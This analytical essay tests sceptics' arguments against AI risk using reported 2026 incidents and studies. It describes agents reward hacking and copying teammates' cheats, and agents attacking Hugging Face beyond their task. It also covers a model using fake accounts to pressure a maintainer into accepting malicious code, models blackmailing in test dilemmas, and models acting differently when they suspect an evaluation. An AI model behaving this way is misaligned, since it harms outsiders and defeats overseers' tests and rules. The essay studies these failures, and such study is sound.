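The dispute over wording may matter less than it seems. Boudry criticises the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for assuming that AI systems have drives. The group defended such language as "useful and predictive", which can be checked. Someone who assumed that the agents wanted to pass, whatever the rules, would have predicted their behaviour better than someone who went by the instructions alone and expected an agent with an impossible task to say so and stop. That doesn't show that the model has a self, but it does suggest that Boudry's two kinds of goal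 leave out tendencies that come from training, without anyone having programmed them, and show up across many tasks without being as fixed as hunger.

### How a score comes between the assigned goal and the learned one

OpenAI's review of its own training shows how such a tendency can arise. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to investigate this, so the account comes only from OpenAI.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden original and compare the outputs with its own. The assigned goal and the learned goal came apart in four steps:

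1. The developers wanted new code that behaved like the original. That was the assigned goal.
2. The training program used a score that stood in for the goal. Honest work of high quality would have earned a good score.
3. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it exactly, which also earned a good score.
4. Training then made everything the agent had done more likely, including the search for a way in.

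The model carries into its next task both skill at writing software and a habit of looking for such openings. In another training task, an agent had to change the time shown on a post on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to do that. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and earned its reward. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the July incident, and that in one of those runs the agent also probed systems outside the task more often. The company also notes that people often want an agent to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

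Impossible tasks are especially bad for training because cheating is the only behavior that training can encourage on them. A common form of reinforcement learning compares each attempt at a task with the average score of all attempts at it. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an impossible task and cheats in one. The cheat scores 1 and the honest attempts score 0, so the average is 0.01. Training strongly encourages the cheat, which is 0.99 above average, and slightly discourages each honest attempt, which is 0.01 below. If 50 of the honest attempts had succeeded, the average would be 0.51, and the cheat would be only 0.49 above it, the same as each honest success.

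Reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not want, is much older than language models. The standard early example is from 2016, when OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted it to win races, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, it scored about 20% more than human players. As with Facebook's click-throughs, the designers had chosen a measure that usually correlated with what they wanted.

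A model can earn a perfect score for the wrong reason, so fixing the score does not solve the whole problem. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right. The score was correct, but as long as the coin stayed where it was, nobody could have told from the results that the program was not looking for coins.

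### An experiment on whom a model tries to please

The same difficulty arises with a model that tries to please its grader. As long as the grader rewards what people want, such a model behaves exactly like one that tries to help people. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two motives by changing what a model believed about the grader.

They generated thousands of fictional documents, including news articles, company memos and training manuals, and trained two copies of the same model on them. According to the documents for one copy, the grader rewarded style A of writing code, while users preferred style B. The documents for the other copy had it the other way round. They described only what each party wanted and never how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

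grader gap = (rate of A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B) − (rate of A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A)

The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both parties, 100 percentage points for one that always followed the grader, and −100 for one that always followed the users. The documents had to give the grader and the users opposing preferences, because a model given only the grader's preference might act as if users shared it.

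The team tested four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow over the run. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the gap changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The models broke their promise at these rates:

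| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended more on the grader than the early version's did, with the difference between the two columns growing from 16 points to 78. The late version was not simply more dishonest, since it kept its promise more often than the early version when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

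A transcript the researchers selected shows the same tendency on a trivial task. A late version of the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but stray text next to the request indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

To check the method, the team also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average gap on one coding habit was 86 points in the first model, compared with 33 in the same model without that training, and 15 points in the second, compared with 2. The method worked less well on a model that the team had trained to please users, since three of four tests showed a slight preference for the grader.

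The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives further reasons for caution. The evidence for growth over time comes from a single training run on mostly short, simple tasks, and the trend was weak or mixed on two of the four main coding tests. The team had to revise its documents many times before the method gave reliable results, and training on them may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The models tested were unfinished versions of o3, not the product OpenAI sold.

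The experiment still poses a problem for the argument that people set the goals. The late version usually followed the grader, even when the leadership in the documents had plainly said it wanted something else. A sceptic can say that the goal of pleasing a grader still came from people, because people build graders, but it was not the goal the leadership had stated. The finding also does not depend on whether a model can want anything. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader, which one can measure even in a system with no desires.

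Reward-seeking does not fully explain the July incident, though. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do this unless it thought it had already lost. Agents did recruit others that had little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose. But Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help other agents. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and believes this habit carried over to situations without one.

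### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how agents influence one another. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions were not to cheat on the tests and, if the agent could not complete the task, to stop and explain why. An honest agent could hand in correct code that failed that test, or report the fault.

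In most experiments, agents could open a shared file that showed their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Vaid varied the file's contents. The rates below are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used for most of the work. They come from several experiments with somewhat different set-ups, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
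|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| No teammates' work, but a sentence saying that code which passes the tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted at first but reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |

The assigned goal, the rule against cheating and the model's weights stayed the same throughout. Only a few lines of text changed, about what other agents had done or what the system would accept. Vaid suggests that the word "accepted" works as a kind of permission. The 44% figure supports this, because those agents had seen no cheat to copy. But an agent can also learn how to pass from a teammate's cheat, which would explain why so many copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

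The July incident followed a similar pattern. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack on Hugging Face quickly joined in.

Vaid's results also give Boudry some support, because the tendency to cheat faded more easily than an evolved drive would. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time if it came up in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

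Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. One message in the team's chat cut the number of cheats from 54 out of 84 to 18. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

Most of these experiments began with a cheat Vaid had planted, and all used programming problems with a faulty test, so they can't show how often cheating starts and spreads in ordinary work. Models also differ a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and in other research Vaid mentions, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

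### What "people set the goals" guarantees

The goals people give a machine do limit what it is likely to do. The July agents' goal was to pass a test, and their attack on Hugging Face died down as their runs ended and it failed to turn up anything useful about the scorer. An agent seeking power for its own sake would have had no reason to stop. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that systems that pursue rewards or similar measures of success are notably safer than ones that plot to control the world's resources. The reward-seeking systems generally have no common goal, and it would take little to satisfy many of them. Redwood still expects them to be extremely dangerous if they ever become vastly more capable than people. Hundreds of the July agents also cooperated without a shared ambition, because similar tasks gave them similar problems.

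But the goal people give a machine does not determine how the machine will pursue it, or what the machine will do when it can't reach it by permitted means. That depends on what training has rewarded and on what the machine reads while it works. A developer can write the rule into the instructions, as OpenAI and Vaid did, and still find that many agents break it.

*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concluded from the break-in that such models are "fundamentally unpredictable and ultimately uncontrollable". The evidence does not support so sweeping a conclusion. OpenAI checked its training records for cheating only afterwards, but they showed it increasing, so the company could have predicted the behaviour. Changing the standing instructions and software also greatly reduced the behaviour. But if a hundredfold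 reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, seven would still have attacked.

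## The argument that a clever machine would understand what people meant

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not misread their instructions, since they described the attack as outside the task in their written reasoning. In older stories about dangerous machines, the whole problem is usually that the machine misreads its instructions. King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and loses his food and his family. A machine told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level floods a town. A machine told to make people happy puts them all on dopamine drips.

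Pinker collects these stories, along with Bostrom's paperclip machine, in Popular Science and calls them self-refuting. He thinks they depend on two premises, each of which combines brilliance with stupidity:

1. People are gifted enough to design an all-knowing, all-powerful machine, but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it.
2. The machine is brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, but so dim that it causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

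While the premise about people is a question of engineering practice, the one about the machine depends on what intelligence includes. Pinker counts the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions in context as part of intelligence, along with the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals. He denies that understanding what people want is an extra that engineers might forget to install. He writes that a robot would respond to "Grab the waiter" by hoisting the maître d' over its head only in a television comedy like *Get Smart*.

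### Why language models are not literal-minded

Pinker was writing in 2018, when AI programs understood very little. One of his examples is a program that captioned a photograph of an impending plane crash "An airplane is parked on the tarmac". He was predicting that a clever machine would understand what people meant, and he has turned out to be largely right. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to make an email less grumpy gets a politer email that still contains the complaint.

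Developers train language models to predict the next words in a text. Suppose a story contains the line "Kill the light", and the next words describe somebody reaching for the switch. Training penalises a model much more if it predicted a gunshot than if it predicted the switch. Over billions of passages, training therefore favours models whose predictions reflect what speakers mean.

Even some of the people most worried about future AI think present models mostly behave as people would want. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), although he remained very worried about later ones.

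The old stories about machines that take instructions too literally are therefore a poor guide to today's AI. They fit better when a machine's goal comes from a score instead of a sentence. Nobody had told the boat-racing program in words to win the race, so it had not misunderstood a request when it drove in circles to collect points.

### Understanding a wish without sharing it

Pinker's argument overlooks that a machine can understand what people want without wanting to do it, much as a con artist understands his victims. This follows from his own point, in the same article, that being smart is different from wanting something.

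Suppose the machine at the dam scores each plan by how well the plan keeps the water level, minus *w* times the number of people who drown. Opening the floodgates scores 1 for the water level but drowns 200 people. A gentler plan scores 0.95 and drowns nobody. Intelligence helps the machine predict the 200 deaths and the engineers' horror, but it does not set *w*. The machine still floods the town if *w* is 0, but chooses the gentler plan if *w* is anything above 0.00025.

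The second figure supports Pinker's argument, because it means that even a slight concern for people would prevent this disaster. But the machine would have to acquire that concern somehow. The same is true of the conflicting goals he mentions, since a machine can balance only the goals it has.

Pinker's supporters could answer that developers don't leave *w* at 0, because they train language models to be helpful, which includes acting on what users mean. Understanding and conduct ought then to develop together, though experiments would have to show whether they do.

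### The attack on a stranger's project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, encountered the problem by accident in July 2026. It asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

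In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. On the face of it, this was the kind of elementary misunderstanding that Pinker thought a brilliant machine would not make.

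Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether a misunderstanding was the cause. A model can take in only so much text at once, so during a long task, software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The team took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the model was on the real internet.

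The researchers then let the model continue its task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator made up the responses so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they gave the model each summary and asked it about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still kept attacking in every run the team observed. If the model had attacked only because it misunderstood, the attacks should have stopped once its answers showed that it understood.

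When the team added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but the order clearly worked far better than the facts had. This is awkward for Pinker's argument that a clever machine does not need everything spelled out. Mythos 5 could work out that the attack was wrong, since it said so when asked, yet it mostly held back only when it had been told not to attack. However, the order appeared in a summary, and it might carry more weight in instructions from a user or developer, where it would normally appear.

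Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that doing so would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. The result depends somewhat on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

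### How the models justified the attack

The models often gave no justification for attacking. Possible harm to real people appeared in their written reasoning in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. They could produce the right judgement when asked, but it often played no visible part in their work.

When Mythos 5 did consider who the maintainer was, it tended to reason badly. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file meant for AI coding assistants, though a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification they judged clearly invalid and counted how often each model used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. All the invalid justifications they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which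 would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect the motive was to complete the task. They admit that their evidence for the cause is indirect, because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic found a similar bias in separate incidents, where its models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet.

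Pinker assumes that a more intelligent machine will interpret its situation better. That is probably true on average, but skill at reasoning also helps a machine, as it helps clever people, to find an interpretation that lets it carry on with what it was doing.

### Results for newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such attacks are. In each one, the model received a hacking challenge with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often it tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge, and read its reasoning to see why it had not done so in the other runs.

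| Model | Tried to attack an outsider | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
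| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom have different causes. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because an attack would be wrong or outside its task, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it expected an attack to fail. A more able model with GPT-5.5's attitude might well attack, and the rates did rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, which suggests that developers can fix the problem. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested has understood what people want, but it may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of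 being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite difficulty, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, although the attacks were still outside the task. Most of the other models treated outside services as real more often than as simulated.

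All these scenarios were hacking challenges with the usual safeguards off, so they provide little evidence of how often a model ignores what people mean when it is booking a flight or tidying a spreadsheet. But they do establish that a model can correctly answer, when asked, that an action is wrong and still take that action.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) make a more ambitious version of Pinker's argument in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. (This is Vincent Müller, not the Viktor Müller who warned about evolvable AI.) They argue that a truly intelligent machine would question its own goals as well as understand other people's. They reduce the standard argument that AI could end humanity to two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can be combined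 with any goal.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but that they use "intelligence" in different senses, which makes the argument invalid. In one premise, a machine would escape human control because of its general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds. In the other, the intelligence that can go with any goal is instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

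Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. General intelligence doesn't work, because a being that has it can reflect on its goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing. Instrumental intelligence looks more promising, but a program that considers only moves on a Go board is not dangerous. To become dangerous, it must look beyond the board and realise, for example, that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can realise this could not also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

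In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) answers that a machine that cares only about winning at Go could consider whether something else is better, but would reject the idea. An intelligent being can likewise consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence leads it to say no. To the machine, "better" means "more wins", so nothing is better than winning. If people define "better" differently, for instance as keeping the Ten Commandments, the machine can reply "Yes, but so what" when told that killing everyone would break them.

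This gives Häggström a principled basis for the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary. The machine considers things beyond the board whenever doing so helps it win, and giving up the goal of winning rarely helps it win. He allows for exceptions. For example, a paperclip machine might agree to care about ecosystems instead if a more powerful machine promised it a huge number of paperclips.

Häggström admits that his reply would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent machine can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. He doubts that all three are true but gives the possibility some probability, so he thinks it lowers the risk without removing it. Even if they were all true, people might not be safe. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral machine might replace human brains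 with something that produced more of it.

His reply works for a machine with a single fixed goal, but he concedes that assuming such goals stay fixed is somewhat circular. Language models don't obviously have such a goal. Their moral vocabulary comes from human writing, and they readily produce the judgements that Müller and Cannon thought the standard argument rules out for machines. Mythos 5 could say that its attack would harm a real person, but this did not stop it. Müller and Cannon rely on the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, but a safety argument needs machines to do so almost always.

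They conclude only that no one has given a sound argument that machines threaten humanity's survival, and they add that they could be wrong. They accept that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Teaching a model to act on what it knows

If intelligence alone does not make a machine act on what it understands, training might. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several training methods at Anthropic, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their main tests placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. In one example, a model wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail", then decided that the stakes justified it.

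The team traced the problem largely to a gap in Claude 4's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools to use, and it did not carry over well to work as an agent. Such a gap could produce a model that gives good answers but then acts badly. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Mythos 5.

The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar dilemma and did the right thing, but this only reduced its rate of harmful choices from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the decision, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much text.

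An even more efficient method was to train the model on conversations in which a user faced a difficult ethical choice and the model gave careful advice. This training set matched the 1% result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though it included none of the AI's own dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered. The rate was 19% when the researchers left out a final step, in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles more closely.

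Giving a model reasons probably helps because an example alone can teach several lessons. A model that sees an AI decline to sabotage a rival might learn that sabotage is wrong, or only that it should be careful with that kind of email. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a statement of the values the models should have, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the statement.

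*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's long document about Claude's character, warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution, together with stories of AI behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. This is some evidence that understanding and conduct can improve together, though the models that recalled more had generally trained on more of these documents, which could explain both results. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests they may have learned about Claude's character without fully adopting it.

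Good behaviour needs to carry over to situations the training did not cover. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test results but not the results of separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The model trained to give advice did better in the audits as well.

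Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. This limit matters because Mythos 5 appears to have carried out its July attack to finish its task. By May 2026 Anthropic had applied these methods to every model it released since Opus 4.5. If Anthropic also applied them to Mythos 5, they did not prevent the attack.

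Seven months after those encouraging results, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, found that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some of their methods carried over and others did not, but it suggests that the successes are not yet typical.

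Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The AISI researchers could see Mythos 5 talk itself into an attack only because it wrote its reasoning down.

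## The argument that engineers test machines before releasing them

If safety training carries over to new situations only some of the time, developers need to find the failures before their customers do. Many sceptics expect them to, because engineers do this with everything else they build. Pinker wrote in Popular Science that AI is like any other technology in that people develop it gradually, test it before they use it, and keep adjusting it afterwards. He quoted Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down"; they just call it building bridges. Pinker thinks AI researchers already work this way, while Russell, who worries about AI far more, thinks they ought to.

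LeCun makes a similar argument from history in his remarks about cars with brakes and early jetliners. The first jetliners killed people, but engineers found out why, and later ones were much safer.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest version of this argument in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect that a machine will have to work reliably in minor jobs before anybody gives it important ones. In one of their examples, a robot sent to a shop to get paperclips as quickly as possible might take the instruction too literally and break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. People would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything bigger. In a restatement from September 2025, they added that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which leaves many opportunities to intervene.

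Driverless cars are a good test of this argument because they act on their own, can kill, and have a longer public safety record than any other autonomous machines of their kind.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, began as a Google project in 2009 and opened fully driverless rides to the general public in 2020, after eleven years of development and trials. Pinker made his argument in 2018, during this period, and wrote that people weren't yet ready to let self-driving cars loose on city streets.

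By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo's own analysis, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured somebody than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or about 183 instead of about 1,024. For crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, the reduction was 95%, or about 3 instead of 58.

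The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. These are some of the largest groups among the injury crashes:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, whoever was at fault. That may explain why it does worst on rear-end collisions, since a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind.

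US companies have to report driverless crashes, even very minor ones, to the federal road safety agency. For human drivers, Waymo used police records from the same counties and kinds of road, and gave more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raised the human figure to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The comparison of serious injuries doesn't use the correction.

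Waymo has an obvious interest in the results, but its crash data are public and its researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, did its own study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that must be reported to the police than human drivers had, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the one city where Waymo's cars crashed more often than people did. Waymo's newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, though that is a different measure.

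None of this shows that Waymo's cars drive better than a careful, sober person, since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo also can't adjust the comparison for the time of day. Analysts have pointed out that the cars keep to roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

The human figures also leave out freeways. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one of them had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, according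 to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

A sceptic can fairly count what happened in November as evidence for the argument. The cars made mistakes that their record on city streets had not predicted, but people noticed the mistakes and took the cars off the freeways.

### Why cars suit this way of working

Waymo's record is strong evidence partly because its cars crash often enough to estimate a rate. Luck could plausibly have shifted the total of 183 injury crashes by about 15%. Even if the true rate were 15% higher, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 80%.

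Many of the failures are also small. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Crashes are hard to overlook because they leave dents and people see them, and engineers can then correct the software in every car.

Before releasing a car, Waymo decides whether it is safe enough using a safety case, a body of evidence separate from the crash record. It then uses the crash record to check whether that decision was sound. This works well when the first failures do little harm and are easy to see, but people who fear machines running amok worry about other kinds of failure.

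### What a clean test can show

Suppose a machine fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that it passes *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

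After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If a company's agents carried out 10 million tasks a day, they could fail up to 3,000 times a day. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the tests alone can't show that.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than American drivers do. Waymo's cars have now driven almost exactly that far, but some have been involved in fatal crashes, so the calculation, which assumes no deaths, no longer applies. Deaths are also still too rare for a precise comparison.

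Bridge builders know how strong steel is, so they can calculate the load a bridge will bear before anyone drives over it. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what a neural network will do in a new situation, so they have to depend much more on trials.

Tests also have to resemble real use. The makers of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, pressurised a section of its cabin more than 15,000 times before it failed. Yet in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, one of them after fewer than 1,300 flights, and 56 people died. Investigators blamed metal fatigue. Before the long test, the engineers had put the same section under extra-high pressure to prove its strength, which made its metal more resistant to fatigue than the metal in aircraft that carried passengers. LeCun is right that engineers learned from such disasters, but the Comet's makers had tested the cabin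 and still missed the weakness.

Test conditions are likely to differ from real use more for AI agents than for self-driving cars, because agents' tasks vary more than city streets do. The same agent may book a flight and then rewrite a payroll program.

### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a piece of aluminium, a language model can sometimes tell whether it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute has been tracking this in its pre-release work on new models. In 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's account of the institute's December 2026 findings.

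A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and a model that does believe it may still act as it would anywhere else. At worst, though, the model would always behave well when it suspected a test, and only the 4% of runs in which it suspected nothing would show how it acts in ordinary use. Only 400 of 10,000 tests without a failure would then be informative. The upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 3/10,000 to 3/400, which allows up to 7,500 failures in a million uses instead of 300.

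Some evidence shows that models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic ran automated audits of Mythos 5.2 in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript. In 43% of transcripts, the investigator linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of the effect's size, or even its direction. The complaint is reasonable, because a test is still useful if the model merely decides to mention its suspicion, but not if it drops a harmful plan because somebody may be watching.

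Narayanan and Kapoor regard deceptive behaviour in tests as an engineering problem that developers should work on both before and after release. Testers have started this work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and also examined how well the models could tell such a simulation from real use. These measurements don't solve the problem, however, and a more capable model will probably be better at spotting what is artificial about a test.

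Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. Each happened during a hacking exercise from the same outside supplier. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet. In these cases, the harm came from the testing that Pinker said engineers would do.

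### Accidents before release

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was driving itself, and an employee behind the wheel was supposed to step in if needed. LeCun had said that nobody would build a car without brakes. Uber's car had brakes, but the company had disabled its automatic emergency braking while the computer was in control, to avoid erratic driving. That system might have applied the brakes in time.

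AI companies also often switch off safeguards during tests, so a model may be most dangerous before any customer has used it. This doesn't fit well with Narayanan and Kapoor's restatement, in which the risks arise at deployment. They could answer that giving an agent access to the live internet is effectively deployment. That seems right, but it means that companies need safeguards in place well before a product's release date.

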